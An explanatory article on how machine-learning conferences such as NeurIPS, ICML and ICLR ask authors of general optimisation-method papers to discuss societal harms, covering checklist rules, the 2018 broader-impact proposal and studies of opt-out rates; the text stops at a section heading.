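# How machine-learning papers weigh the benefits and harms of better optimisation methods

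## What a general optimisation method is, and why papers began to discuss harm

In machine learning, optimisation means searching for the settings that make a chosen score as good as possible. An optimisation method, or optimiser, is the procedure that does the searching. In a neural network, these settings are the weights, the numbers that turn an input into an output. Researchers publish new optimisers every year, and a good one speeds up nearly everything people train with it. Since 2020 the large machine-learning conferences have asked authors to discuss the harm their work could do as well as the good. This is harder for a faster optimiser than for a face recognition system, because researchers usually have no idea what people will train with the optimiser.

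### A score, some settings and a rule for changing them

Take a network that predicts house prices. Its settings are its weights. Its score is its average error on houses with known prices; researchers call a score of this kind the loss, and lower is better. The rule for changing the weights is, in its simplest form, a single line known as the gradient step:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

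The gradient lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Subtracting the gradient from the weights therefore moves each one in the direction that lowers the loss. The step size, also called the learning rate, controls how far the weights move.

An example with one weight, w, and the loss (w − 3)² illustrates the rule. The loss is lowest at w = 3. Starting from w = 0, the loss is 9 and the gradient, 2(w − 3), is −6. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 0 − 0.1 × (−6) = 0.6, and the loss drops to 5.76. Another step gives a weight of 1.08 and a loss of about 3.69. With a step size of 1, the weight alternates between 0 and 6 forever. With any larger step size, it moves further from 3 at every step, without limit.

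Training a real network repeats this step many thousands of times on millions or billions of weights, usually with a gradient estimated from a small random batch of examples. Most papers on optimisers propose a change to some part of the step. Momentum methods replace the gradient with a running average of recent gradients. Adam, a widely used optimiser, also gives each weight its own step size. SignSGD keeps only the plus or minus sign of each number in the gradient, so machines training a network together send each other far less data.

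Black-box optimisation repeatedly tries settings and uses their scores to choose what to try next, without a gradient or any view of how the settings produced the scores. It suits problems where no gradient is available, such as choosing the temperature and timing of a chemical process or the step size for someone else's training run. One well-known version fits a statistical model, called a Gaussian process, to the scores so far. The model gives a predicted score and a margin of uncertainty for each untried setting, and the method next tries the setting where the sum of the two is highest. Black-box methods have less information to work with than gradient-based ones. One gradient calculation gives a slope for every weight and takes only a few times as much computation as the loss itself, whereas a black-box method that nudged the weights one by one would need a new evaluation for each.

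### The same rule in three hands

Suppose a hospital group trains a network to find tumours in scans, using a loss that measures disagreement with radiologists' diagnoses. An advertising firm trains a network to predict which users will click, and its loss measures disagreement with recorded clicks. Somebody else trains a network to forge photographs, and the loss measures how easily a second network can tell the forgeries from real pictures. All three can use the same code for the update rule, even though their data, networks and losses differ, because the rule takes in only a list of weights and a list of slopes.

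The method is general because people can use it wherever a problem has the right mathematical form. If a new rule reached the same loss in a tenth fewer steps, the hospital group would get its detector a little sooner, the advertising firm would pay a little less for computing, and thousands of other users would gain something similar without thinking about the optimiser. In practice, the saving would vary from one task to another. This is a diffuse benefit, small for each user and spread over many of them.

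A better optimisation method also helps the forger. If the forger means to defraud someone, that is misuse, the use of a method by a person who intends harm. The term does not cover the advertising model, which does exactly what its owner wants even if it has a bad effect on the people who see the advertisements. An author who considers only misuse will leave out this second kind of harm.

### Why the demand fell on peer review

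Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) are among the most prestigious, and they reject most of the papers they receive. Authors submit a finished paper by a deadline, with their names removed. The organisers send it to several reviewers, most of whom also submit to these conferences. The reviewers judge whether the work is sound, new and valuable, and the authors reply. A more senior researcher then reads the exchange and recommends acceptance or rejection.

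Other kinds of review exist, but they tend to miss optimisers. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) compares several. Institutional review boards, which approve research on people, have historically been rare in computer science, and they look at direct effects on human subjects, which a new update rule doesn't have. Funding bodies ask about effects on society, but mostly about benefits. A conference can ask every author about these effects, but Prunkl and colleagues note that the research is complete by then.

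Conferences now raise the question of harm in a few ways. An impact statement is the part of a paper, or the answer in its checklist, that discusses effects on society. A paper checklist is a fixed list of questions about research practice that authors answer and submit with the paper. For instance, the NeurIPS checklist for *Learning Biological Hierarchies in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) includes a question on whether the paper discusses both positive and negative societal impacts. The authors answer "Yes" and refer to their introduction, their discussion and an impact statement in an appendix. In an ethics review, people appointed to judge ethical concerns separately read a submission that an ordinary reviewer has flagged. Few papers go through this review. Prunkl and colleagues report thirteen at NeurIPS in 2020.

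### The proposal of 2018

Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021), in *It's Time to Do Something*, argued for using peer review in this way. The twelve computer scientists first published the text in 2018 as a blog post for the Future of Computing Academy, a group within the Association for Computing Machinery. They objected that computing researchers advertised the benefits of their work but left out the harms, as if doctors reported what a treatment cures but not its side effects. They proposed that reviewers require papers and grant proposals to "rigorously consider all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative", and to support their claims about those impacts with citations. As a first test of what counts as reasonable, they suggested that authors address any relevant harm that had already drawn significant media coverage.

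Hecht and colleagues did not want reviewers to block harmful papers. If a project's likely net effect was bad, they wanted researchers to first describe a technology or policy that could fix it. If nothing could, they thought reviewers should be very critical of a grant proposal, since taxpayers would be funding work that harmed them, but that conferences should still publish the paper. Researchers' reputations would then depend on how the research community judged the projects they chose. Hecht later told Quartz that repeatedly having to present negative impacts would affect what people decided to work on.

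The authors expected the objection that nobody can foresee all the uses of a technology, and gave two answers. First, researchers already make uncertain predictions when they promise benefits, so uncertainty does not excuse leaving out only the harms. Second, many uses are fairly predictable. For example, it was clear years ahead that self-driving vehicles might disrupt the job market. This second answer is much weaker for an optimiser than for a vehicle. The media test is also of little help for optimisers, because newspapers do not report on the harms of optimisation techniques such as momentum.

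One of Hecht and colleagues' worked examples is closer to the case of optimisers. Advances in storage and graphics processors, they wrote, had made it cheap to keep and process huge amounts of data, and companies responded by collecting everything they could about their users. Researchers in those fields should therefore discuss privacy. The same reasoning applies to optimisers, since people make more of something when an input to it gets cheaper. But the harm in the example follows from a whole trend in hardware, and Hecht and colleagues do not explain how a researcher should work out one paper's share of it. They also foresaw that some authors would write boilerplate, and judged even that better than nothing. Two years later NeurIPS introduced its own requirement, which followed the proposal closely.

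### The value-free ideal

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, present the proposal as a challenge to the older value-free ideal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* distinguishes four stages at which values may affect science: choosing a problem, gathering evidence, accepting a hypothesis, and spreading and applying the results. The ideal, as philosophers use the term, covers only the second and third stages, where scientists should be guided by cognitive values such as accuracy and simplicity and keep out moral and political ones as far as they can. Almost everyone accepts that moral and political values shape the choice of problem and the use of results.

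On that reading, an impact statement doesn't violate neutrality, because it concerns which projects people take up and what becomes of them. The proposal conflicted with a looser attitude, also called neutrality, which *From Model Performance to Claim* (2024) describes as the view that social and ethical considerations lie outside a scientist's obligations. A related belief is that technology is neutral because people can use it for good or bad ends. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) lists the claims that usually accompany it, including that long-term impacts are too hard to predict and that social effects are outside the expertise of machine-learning researchers. *Making Intelligence* (2022) cautions that this notion of neutrality differs from the philosophers' one. Few technologies fit the looser notion as well as an optimiser does.

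The philosophers' debate contains an early version of the problem facing someone who publishes an optimiser. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that evidence never settles a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one, such as the hypothesis that a drug is safe, must judge how bad it would be to be wrong. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that a general law, such as Newton's law of gravitation, is used in far too many contexts for a scientist to base the decision to accept it on the consequences of error. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeffrey advised scientists to stop accepting and rejecting hypotheses and to report only the evidence and perhaps a probability. A scientist can follow this advice by reporting that a law is 90 per cent probable and leaving the decision to others. An optimiser's update rule is similarly general, but the advice is harder to apply to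 it because publishing a tool makes it available for every use at once.

Douglas took Rudner's position further in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*. Douglas argues that society expects everyone else to consider the unintended consequences of their actions, and that scientists could claim an exemption only if truth outranked every other good or if someone else considered the consequences for them. Douglas finds neither condition met. But the argument concerns science that informs public policy, and Douglas expressly leaves aside science that people use to develop new technologies. Douglas also grants that the consequences of error are sometimes so opaque that nobody could be expected to foresee them, and researchers who write optimisation papers might well say this of their own work.

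### What influential papers discussed before 2020

The study by Birhane and colleagues is the best baseline for the period before the conferences asked for a discussion of harm. They read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, annotating more than 3,500 sentences. They also graded each paper on how far it connected its project to a societal need and how far it discussed potential harm. Two annotators worked independently on 40 per cent of the papers and reached substantial agreement on both grades.

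Ninety-eight of the hundred papers, even those on face-swapping and video synthesis, did not mention potential negative impacts. Of the other two, one introduced a language-understanding benchmark and mentioned the possibility of such impacts without discussing it. The other did discuss it, but that paper was about defending against machine-written fake news, where harm is the subject.

Their list includes several papers on optimisation methods, including ones on a fix for SignSGD, training across a decentralised network of machines, Gaussian process optimisation and an accelerated gradient method. All four got the lowest grade on discussion of harm. On the other scale, the SignSGD and Gaussian process papers mentioned no societal need, the decentralised-training paper stated one without explaining how the work connected to it, and the accelerated gradient paper offered some justification.

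This complicates the argument of Hecht and colleagues, who assumed that papers already promised benefits and only needed to add the harms. Across the whole sample, 68 per cent of papers mentioned no societal need, so they cannot be accused of presenting only the benefits to society. The papers did promise performance (96 per cent) and efficiency (84 per cent), and new optimisers typically offer efficiency. Birhane and colleagues found that efficiency generally meant being able to train something bigger with the same resources. No paper offered evidence that efficiency would help communities with few resources or reduce the use of hardware, data or energy.

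The researchers chose the most cited papers because such papers reflect and shape what the field admires, so the 98 per cent figure is not an estimate for ordinary submissions. They would have missed a remark about harm in a methods section or an appendix. Optimisation papers make up only a small part of the hundred. None of the papers gave a reason for leaving harm out, so the count does not show whether their authors had considered the question and found nothing worth reporting, or had never considered it.

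## What the conference rules ask of papers on general methods

In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring papers to discuss their broader impact, but it let authors decline if their work was general enough. It has rewritten the rule several times since then, and it still doesn't require a paper on a generic optimiser to warn about misuse. What this exemption covers, and whether other conferences offer the same one, depends on the wording of a few sentences in their rules.

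### A required statement with a way out

In the NeurIPS 2020 *Call For Papers*, the organisers required each paper to include a statement of its potential broader impact, covering "both positive and negative outcomes". The statement went on extra pages after the eight pages of content.

In its answers to authors' questions, NeurIPS (2020) confirmed that everyone had to include the section. But authors could write in it that a discussion was not applicable if their work was very theoretical or "general enough that there is no particular application foreseen". For theoretical papers with no foreseeable impact, the organisers supplied the sentence "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence". A statement is an opt-out if it contains only the claim that impacts are not applicable or not foreseeable. Authors whose method had a reasonable chance of some broader impact got a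 different outline, with room for a benefit, a negative consequence and the result of a failure.

An optimiser fits both descriptions, since it is general and has a good chance of affecting something. "No particular application" could mean no application at all or no single one. A researcher presenting an optimiser can foresee thousands of applications and has no reason to pick one, so only the second reading lets them opt out. The words "general enough" favour that reading, because a method with no applications would hardly count as general.

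Elsewhere in the 2020 call, the organisers said that papers on algorithms should illustrate "how the algorithm might eventually materialize into a machine learning application". Researchers presenting an optimiser were therefore expected to imagine a use for it when arguing that their paper mattered, but could decline to do so when discussing harm.

In VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020), Michael Littman, the conference's communications chair, said that norms for societal-impact statements were not yet well established and would probably take shape over the next several conferences. VentureBeat also reported that the organisers of the 2019 conference had talked of making authors state their model's carbon footprint. The 2020 call did not explicitly require this. Such a rule would have suited optimiser papers better than most, because their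 authors already measure how much training a method saves.

### The checklist of 2021

A year later the programme chairs, who run the review process, replaced the separate statement with a paper checklist. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) give their reasons in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*. From survey responses, a workshop on broader impacts and conversations with researchers, they concluded that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. They built the checklist into the paper template, hoping that authors would think about responsible research early on. They also wanted to keep the burden minimal, so authors could mark a question "n/a" without much extra work.

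The new question on society covered only negative impacts. Authors could discuss these anywhere in the paper, but the discussion now had to fit within the page limit. The chairs raised the limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to prioritise societal impacts in the added space, though authors could still use it for other material, such as another experiment. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation* (2022) describes the discussion under the 2021 rules as encouraged rather than required.

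NeurIPS also published its first ethics guidelines that year. *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines* (Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2021) explains that the conference had run ethics reviews in 2020 without public guidance on which practices or outcomes counted as ethically relevant. The committee now expected authors to consider the broader context of their work and comment on its foreseeable applications. This is a lot to ask of a paper on a general method, since practically every use of machine learning is a foreseeable application of a good optimiser.

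In 2023, the NeurIPS checklist question on broader impacts began with the condition "If appropriate for the scope and focus of your paper", which gave authors an easy reason to skip it if their paper was on a general method. By 2025, NeurIPS was telling authors that they did not need a section on broader impacts but should still consider any potential negative ones. They could put the discussion in the supplemental material, but it could not exceed the page limit. These instructions are hard to reconcile because technical appendices do not count towards the limit.

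### Item 10 and the direct-path rule

Item 10 of the sixteen on the 2026 NeurIPS checklist concerns broader impacts. NeurIPS has dropped the condition about scope and again asks about positive and negative impacts together. Authors answer "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and justify the answer in a sentence or two. NeurIPS rejects papers that lack a checklist without reviewing them, and publishes the answers with every accepted paper.

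The NeurIPS checklist begins by defining "N/A" to mean either that the question does not apply to the paper or that the information is not available. For item 10, however, "N/A" means that the work has no societal impact. That is true of few optimisers, because one that saves anyone time or money has an impact. If a paper on an optimiser leaves out the discussion of impact, "No" is the more accurate answer, with a sentence explaining the omission. Neither answer is generally a ground for rejection. The items on a paper's claims and on reproducing its experiments include a warning that reviewers will take certain answers badly, but item 10 does not.

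In its guidance under item 10, NeurIPS expects many papers to be foundational research with no tie to a particular application. Authors should still point out a harm if there is "a direct path to any negative applications". For example, an author who improves generative models, the kind that produce images or text, can legitimately point out that people could use them to make deepfakes (realistic fake pictures or recordings of real people) for disinformation. But an author who presents "a generic algorithm for optimizing neural networks" need not point out that people could use it to train deepfake models faster.

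NeurIPS does not define "direct", so authors have to work out its meaning from these examples. One difference between them is how many steps misuse takes. A forger can use a better image generator as it is, but a forger with a better optimiser must still collect pictures, choose a network and train it.

Counting the steps between a paper and a harmful use does not fully explain which papers need a warning. If one paper halved the training time of face generators only, and another presented an optimiser that halved the training time of every network, a forger training a face generator would save the same amount of time with either and have the same steps left to take. Yet the first paper seems to call for a warning, while NeurIPS expressly excuses the second. Directness therefore cannot measure how much a paper helps a wrongdoer. The two papers differ in how many other uses they have, so in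 practice "direct" seems to mean something close to "specific".

NeurIPS also asks authors to consider harm from technology that works as intended, technology that gives incorrect results, and misuse. Both deepfake examples are about misuse. NeurIPS gives no example of a general method that causes harm even though its users mean well, as with the advertising firm and its cheaper click predictor.

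At the end of item 10, NeurIPS lists ways authors could reduce harm, such as restricting who can obtain a model and monitoring for misuse. The last is "improving the efficiency and accessibility of ML", which a faster optimiser does. NeurIPS does not explain which harm this would reduce, but the most likely candidates are energy use and the advantage of organisations that can afford the most computing. An energy saving depends on other people at least as much as a deepfake does, because they have to adopt the optimiser and train the models they would have trained anyway, rather than use the saving to train bigger ones. But NeurIPS applies the direct-path rule to negative applications and sets no comparable test for benefits, so an author can present faster training as a way to reduce harm without having to mention that it could also contribute to harm.

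The examples of harm in item 10 also omit the environmental impact of training huge models, the harm most closely connected with optimisers. Beygelzimer and colleagues had included it among their examples in 2021. The 2026 examples cover malicious or unintended uses, fairness, privacy and security. Authors also answer a separate item about how much computing each experiment took, and whether the whole project took more than the paper reports. That item does not cover the computing that other people later do with the optimiser.

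### The wider Code of Ethics

Item 9 of the same checklist asks authors whether their research conforms "in every respect" to the NeurIPS Code of Ethics, which covers more than item 10. In the code, NeurIPS (2026) tells researchers to consider foreseeable situations in which people could use their technology to harm others "through its direct application, side effects, or potential misuse". They should also consider whether their research will damage the environment, for instance by "increasing societal consumption". That description fits a method that reduces the computation needed for training, if people respond by training more.

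Two consecutive items in the NeurIPS checklist set different standards for a paper on a generic optimiser. Deepfakes made with the help of a faster optimiser are foreseeable, since NeurIPS uses them in its own example, so they fall within the code of ethics. But the paper can leave them out under item 10 because the path from the optimiser to deepfakes is not direct.

The items can be reconciled by reading the code as governing what researchers consider and the checklist as governing what they write down. NeurIPS partly supports this reading by describing the checklist as the place for "more concrete communication requirements". But the code also includes an instruction to communicate the "known or anticipated consequences of research", with no mention of a direct path. An author who has considered deepfakes, as the code requires, has anticipated them, so this instruction seems to cover them.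 The specific example in item 10 presumably overrides the general instruction, although NeurIPS does not say so.

Enforcement is light under either reading. NeurIPS tells reviewers to reward authors, not punish them, for being open about limitations and potential negative impact. The review form asks whether the authors have adequately addressed both, and reviewers enter "yes" if satisfied or write suggestions if not. The form has no separate score for candour, although the descriptions of the two highest overall scores include having no unaddressed ethical considerations. An author who relies on the exception can receive the same "yes" as one who writes half a page on the harms of cheaper training, and can use that half page for results.

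Reviewers can also flag a paper for ethics review if they suspect it violates the code, though they have little to flag when a paper barely discusses the effects of an update rule. In 2020, according to VentureBeat, Littman said that a flagged paper could be accepted only if the ethics reviewers assessed it positively. Since 2021 the ethics reviewers have only advised, and the programme chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds in extreme cases.

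### ICML's template sentence

ICML began by adapting the 2022 NeurIPS checklist into a set of guidelines for its 2023 conference. Authors had to check whether they had discussed potential negative impacts, such as a direct path to negative applications, harm to some people even where others benefit, or harm from intended use or misuse. The guidelines contained no exception for general methods and no example about optimisers.

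For 2024, ICML began requiring a separate impact statement in every paper, outside the page limit. NeurIPS had dropped the same requirement three years earlier. ICML also offered a two-sentence template. Authors who use it state that the goal of their work is to advance machine learning and that the work has many potential consequences for society, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML still offered the template for 2026, with the grammar corrected to "none of which".

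ICML lets authors use its template sentence word for word when the impacts of their work are those that are "well established when advancing the field of machine learning". This condition concerns how familiar an impact is, not how large. Cheaper training is one of the most familiar results of progress in machine learning, so almost any paper on an optimiser qualifies. Authors who used the opt-out that NeurIPS supplied in 2020 denied that their work had any foreseeable consequence, whereas ICML's sentence says that there are many without naming them. That is a more accurate description of an optimiser, but it is equally uninformative.

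ICML encourages authors to think about whether something does deserve discussion, warning that the statement "will be apparent if the paper is later flagged for ethics review". Jessica Hullman, who had helped analyse the NeurIPS statements of 2020, called the text slightly amusing in *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*, because it sounded like what authors would be thinking even if nobody had asked them for a statement.

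The template sentence is also easy to use. In its 2025 example paper, which shows authors how to format a submission, ICML printed the sentence under the heading "Impact Statement" and told authors that a simple statement of this kind "will suffice". ICML was slower to offer advice on writing a longer statement. On 8 May 2025, more than three months after the submission deadline, it updated its call for papers with a link to a guide written for NeurIPS 2020.

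On its 2026 review form, ICML asks reviewers whether the authors have adequately discussed potential negative societal impact and, like NeurIPS, tells them to reward openness. The template sentence that ICML supplies contains no such discussion, so reviewers must decide whether it is adequate for the paper in question.

### From "whenever there are risks" to "directly associated"

ICML publishes its ethical standards separately from its call for papers, and the 2025 revision of those standards matters more for general methods than anything in the call. The 2024 version, in ICML's *Publication Ethics*, required authors to make a reasonable effort to identify risks, and to explain their decisions and potential mitigations "whenever there are risks associated with the proposed methods". The 2025 version applies to risks "directly associated" with the methods, and strongly encourages authors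 to propose mitigations where feasible rather than expecting them to. It also says authors do not have to deal comprehensively with risks beyond what their research can reasonably cover, chiefly those that arise when people use general-purpose methods in "unforeseeable or speculative ways". The 2026 text, in ICML's *Research Ethics*, is the same.

The revision that exempted general methods also loosened other standards. In 2024, a paper on an application such as weapons had to include reasonable recommendations for reducing the risks. From 2025, its authors "may also suggest" some, where this is appropriate and within the scope of the work.

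Read literally, ICML's exemption is narrower than NeurIPS's. It covers general-purpose methods only where the use is unforeseeable or speculative. Training a deepfake model is neither, because people already do it and need an optimiser to do so. Even for an exempt risk, ICML excuses authors only from addressing it comprehensively, which suggests that a brief mention might still be appropriate. NeurIPS does not require a paper on a generic optimiser to mention deepfakes at all, however foreseeable they are.

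In practice, the template sentence mostly removes this difference, because an ICML author with a foreseeable but familiar risk to report can use the ready-made text and add nothing. Reviewers also have no specific category for flagging environmental harm or the combined effect of many small uses. Their categories include discrimination, inappropriate applications, privacy and legal compliance, as well as "Other".

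### ICLR and other venues

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another of the field's large conferences, asks for less in writing. Its 2027 guidelines recommend an ethics statement of up to one page, outside the page limit, only for authors who think their paper raises questions under its code of ethics. The one mandatory statement is on the use of AI, so an author who submits an optimiser does not have to discuss its possible effects on society.

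All ICLR authors must still read and acknowledge the code, and its principles are broad. ICLR defines harm as negative consequences, and notes that well-intended actions may lead to harm even when they achieve their aim. This would cover the advertising firm and its cheaper click predictor. ICLR also wants researchers to consider environmental harm from both producing and applying their research. But it asks for a written discussion of wider impacts only "whenever necessary", and leaves the author to judge when that is.

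ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist*, for research on language processing, is largely based on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist. Its organisers expect authors to discuss any potential positive or negative societal impacts in the paper.

Conference rules apply to only part of the research on optimisation. Mathematicians and operations researchers also publish new methods in journals such as *Mathematical Programming*, *SIAM Journal on Optimization* and *Operations Research*, which have their own editorial policies.

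### Three imagined papers

Suppose a research group submits a paper on a network that generates more convincing portraits of nonexistent people than any earlier network. The direct-path rule clearly applies, because NeurIPS lists fake profiles among its examples of harm and the portraits could be used in them as they are. If the group releases the network, it must also describe its safeguards under item 11, which covers models with a high risk of misuse. The group has to point out the danger, but NeurIPS does not ask it to estimate how many fake profiles will result or to judge whether the benefits outweigh the harm.

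Another group might submit an optimiser for all neural networks, with a proof that it converges, meaning that its steps settle towards a solution, and tests on small standard problems. The NeurIPS rules give almost this case as an example of a paper that need not discuss harmful uses.

The case becomes harder if the group also tests the optimiser on a face generator, finds its largest saving there, and reports the result in the abstract. The update rule is as generic as before, so the 2026 NeurIPS example still seems to cover it. The 2020 exception would fit less well, because the group has now foreseen a particular application. ICML's exemption would not fit, since a use the group has carried out itself is neither unforeseeable nor speculative. The group could still try the template sentence, arguing that faster training is a well-established result of progress in the field.

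The last paper is about an optimiser tuned for one surveillance task, training networks to recognise the same person on different cameras across a city. It works well because the data are unusual, with a great many people and only a few pictures of each. The path from the research to harm looks direct, because surveillance is on NeurIPS's list of harms, the authors chose the task, and the harm can occur when the system works as its owner intends. Under the code of ethics, nobody should use surveillance to endanger individual well-being, and the authors should check local law before they analyse bulk surveillance data.

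But other problems also involve many categories with few examples of each. A biologist may need to recognise many individual whales from a few photographs of each, and a shop may need to do the same for the products in a large catalogue. The authors could retitle the paper as an optimiser for such problems and report the camera results in one row of a table, beside the whales. The optimiser would be mathematically identical and just as useful to a police force, but the paper would look much more like the generic algorithm that NeurIPS excuses. A reviewer who noticed the row could ask for a sentence about surveillance, and the authors could reply that their method is generic. Neither NeurIPS nor ICML specifies whether the title, the experiments or the update rule determines if a method is generic.

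## What large samples of statements contain

Birhane and colleagues read 100 influential papers from before conferences asked about harm, and 98 of them mentioned none. In 2020 NeurIPS required authors to write impact statements, which gave researchers nearly two thousand to study. Other researchers have examined the shorter discussions and checklist answers that came later. None of these studies is about optimisers alone, and only one separates optimisation papers from the rest. In that study, about a quarter of the optimisation papers opted out of the statement, as NeurIPS allowed, and the rest included one, usually brief.

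### How many authors opted out

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2022) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers at the 2020 conference and grouped them by the main subject area each paper's authors chose at submission.

To count opt-outs, they had to tell a refusal from a short answer. They assumed that anyone who wrote more than 60 words was making an attempt, and classed those statements as genuine on length alone. That left 361 statements, which they labelled by hand. They judged 185 of them to be opt-outs, about 10 per cent of all papers. The rate depended heavily on the subject:

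| Main subject area | Papers | Opted out | Mean length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 195 | 25% | 117 |
| Optimisation | 125 | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 283 | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 1,898 | 10% | 169 |

Theory and optimisation papers made up 17 per cent of the conference but more than 40 per cent of the opt-outs. Opt-out rates differed much less between universities and companies (11 per cent for purely academic papers and 7 per cent for purely industrial ones) and between North America, Europe and Asia.

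Labelling the short statements involved some guesswork, because Ashurst and colleagues found 74 of them ambiguous. Some authors implied that a discussion did not apply to them but then named real-world applications. Others said that their method "brings risk" without elaborating. The researchers counted 45 of the 74 as opt-outs. Counting none of them would have made the overall rate about 7 per cent, and counting all of them would have made it about 11 per cent. The rate for optimisation is less certain, because that group has only 125 papers, so ten doubtful cases would move it by eight percentage points. The researchers do not say how many of the doubtful cases were in that group. The 60-word rule also misses longer opt-outs.

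Opt-outs lower the average length of the optimisation statements, but they account for only part of the gap. Across the conference, the mean was 169 words with opt-outs and 184 without, which implies that a typical opt-out was about 30 words long. If opt-outs were about as long in optimisation, the other statements there averaged about 145 words. Length is a poor guide to quality, and one very long statement can noticeably raise the average for a small subject area. The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3.

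The subject area "Optimisation" also doesn't correspond exactly to papers presenting an optimiser. Someone with a new training rule could have filed the paper under deep learning or under algorithms, the largest area, and a paper filed under optimisation might contain only a proof. The 24 per cent is the closest available figure for papers presenting optimisers, but it doesn't measure them directly.

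Perhaps more surprisingly, three quarters of authors in theory and optimisation did not opt out, although NeurIPS had said they could if their work was very theoretical or general. Ashurst and colleagues think this suggests that the requirement prompted reflection, but caution could also explain it. As Nanayakkara and colleagues point out, NeurIPS had promised not to reject a paper solely because of its impact statement, but had also announced that it might reject papers on ethical grounds. Authors who were unsure how these policies fitted together had good reason not to opt out.

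### Counting good and bad words

Ashurst and colleagues also tried to measure whether authors wrote more about benefits than harms. They used WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, to list synonyms of "positive" and "negative", and counted how often these words appeared without a negation. The average statement had 4.6 positive words and 3.6 negative ones. Synonyms of "strength" also outnumbered synonyms of "limitation", 1.3 to 0.6.

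This is a crude proxy, as the researchers acknowledge. A statement that a method could help doctors find tumours sooner describes a benefit without using any synonym of "positive". Repeating the instruction to discuss "both positive and negative outcomes" adds to both counts without describing any outcome. In optimisation papers the words can also be purely mathematical, as in "positive definite matrix" or "negative gradient". A difference of one word per statement is small enough that such miscounts could explain it.

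More sophisticated software also has trouble with this task. Karamolegkou, Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP*, asked four language models to list the ethical concerns in statements from papers on language processing. In one statement, the writers foresaw no significant harm from their work and added that it protected users' privacy. The human annotators agreed that this statement raised no concern. Only one of the four models gave that answer, and another listed "significant harm" as a concern.

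### Efficiency as its own reward

Nanayakkara and colleagues read statements from the 2020 papers in random order until new ones stopped adding themes, at about 300, and then went back and counted selected themes. One researcher coded the statements and discussed the coding with the other two at intervals, so there is no independent second count to check the percentages against. They did not separate the results by subject area.

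Efficiency was the most common type of impact counted, appearing in 30 per cent of the statements, ahead of bias and fairness (24 per cent), robustness and reliability (21 per cent) and privacy (19 per cent). Efficiency is the benefit an optimiser usually offers, so the passages about it come closest in the sample to a general account of what faster methods are good for.

Some authors explained who would benefit. One group expected its method to lower the cost of delivering parcels with swarms of drones. Another, with a faster way to fit a family of statistical models, wrote that researchers could now analyse data sets that had previously required a computing cluster. Others treated efficiency as good in itself. They hoped to make a method "more tractable, efficient, and broadly applicable" and did not say what anyone would use it for. Nanayakkara and colleagues do not report how many statements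 were of each kind.

Authors mentioned the environment in 10 per cent of statements, often to claim that using less computation would save energy or reduce the carbon footprint of building models. Some acknowledged the energy their own methods used. Only three of the 300 statements recommended greater efficiency as a way to reduce environmental damage in future. Ashurst and colleagues listed the 30 most frequent words related to society in all the 2020 statements. The list includes privacy, fairness, safety and medicine, but not energy.

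A few authors recognised that efficiency could do harm. One group, which had made neural networks cheaper to run on devices, warned that surveillance could get worse because more people could afford such devices. Hecht and colleagues had made the same point about cheap data storage. Yet authors made 17 statements about "democratisation", meaning that more people could use a technology, and nearly always presented it as a benefit. In one exception, a group that had built an image-generation tool noted that wider access would also make harmful deepfakes easier to produce.

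### Too theoretical, too general or nothing new

In 27 of the 300 statements (9 per cent), authors concluded that because their work was theoretical, it had no foreseeable consequences, or at least no negative or ethical ones. Some of these authors denied only direct harm and still listed benefits. In another 30 statements (10 per cent), authors also described their work as theoretical but named possible or indirect effects, such as better tools for keeping people's online activity private.

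Researchers who developed general methods had a related difficulty. Some wrote that the effects depended on the application and so were hard to discuss. Others dealt with this in a line near the end. One group wrote mostly about benefits, then observed that any reinforcement learning method (one that learns by trial and error) could end up in military use, adding "Our work is no exception." That is true, but it applies equally to every other paper on reinforcement learning, so it doesn't help a reader compare two of them.

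Another defence was that the work added nothing new. Biggs and colleagues, whose statement is in the sample, discussed possible harm but described their method as "an improvement of existing capabilities" and not a radical new one, and concluded that it was unlikely to facilitate misuse of technology that anyone could already obtain. Almost anyone who develops an optimiser could write the same, since a faster optimiser mostly lets people do sooner what they could already do, but making a harmful activity easier may matter even if the activity is old. Ashurst and colleagues found other authors who considered only new impacts, and some who considered only immediate ones, in one case those expected within six months. An optimiser's largest effects would come after other people had adopted it, so a six-month limit would exclude most of them.

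In *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) suspected that authors often leave harms out because they cannot picture them. The title borrows a phrase that the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke used for failures to foresee things that seem predictable afterwards. Nanayakkara and colleagues report that the three had looked at 35 of the 2020 statements, in papers posted online before the conference. The three advised considering a wider range of affected people, uses and kinds of harm than a checklist would prompt.

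This advice helps most when a system has a definite purpose that its designers have thought about too narrowly. Designers of optimisers instead have too many uses to choose from. Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford offer their explanation as a conjecture, and the statements cannot confirm it, since a harm may be missing because the author never thought of it or because the author dismissed it.

### When the discussion became optional

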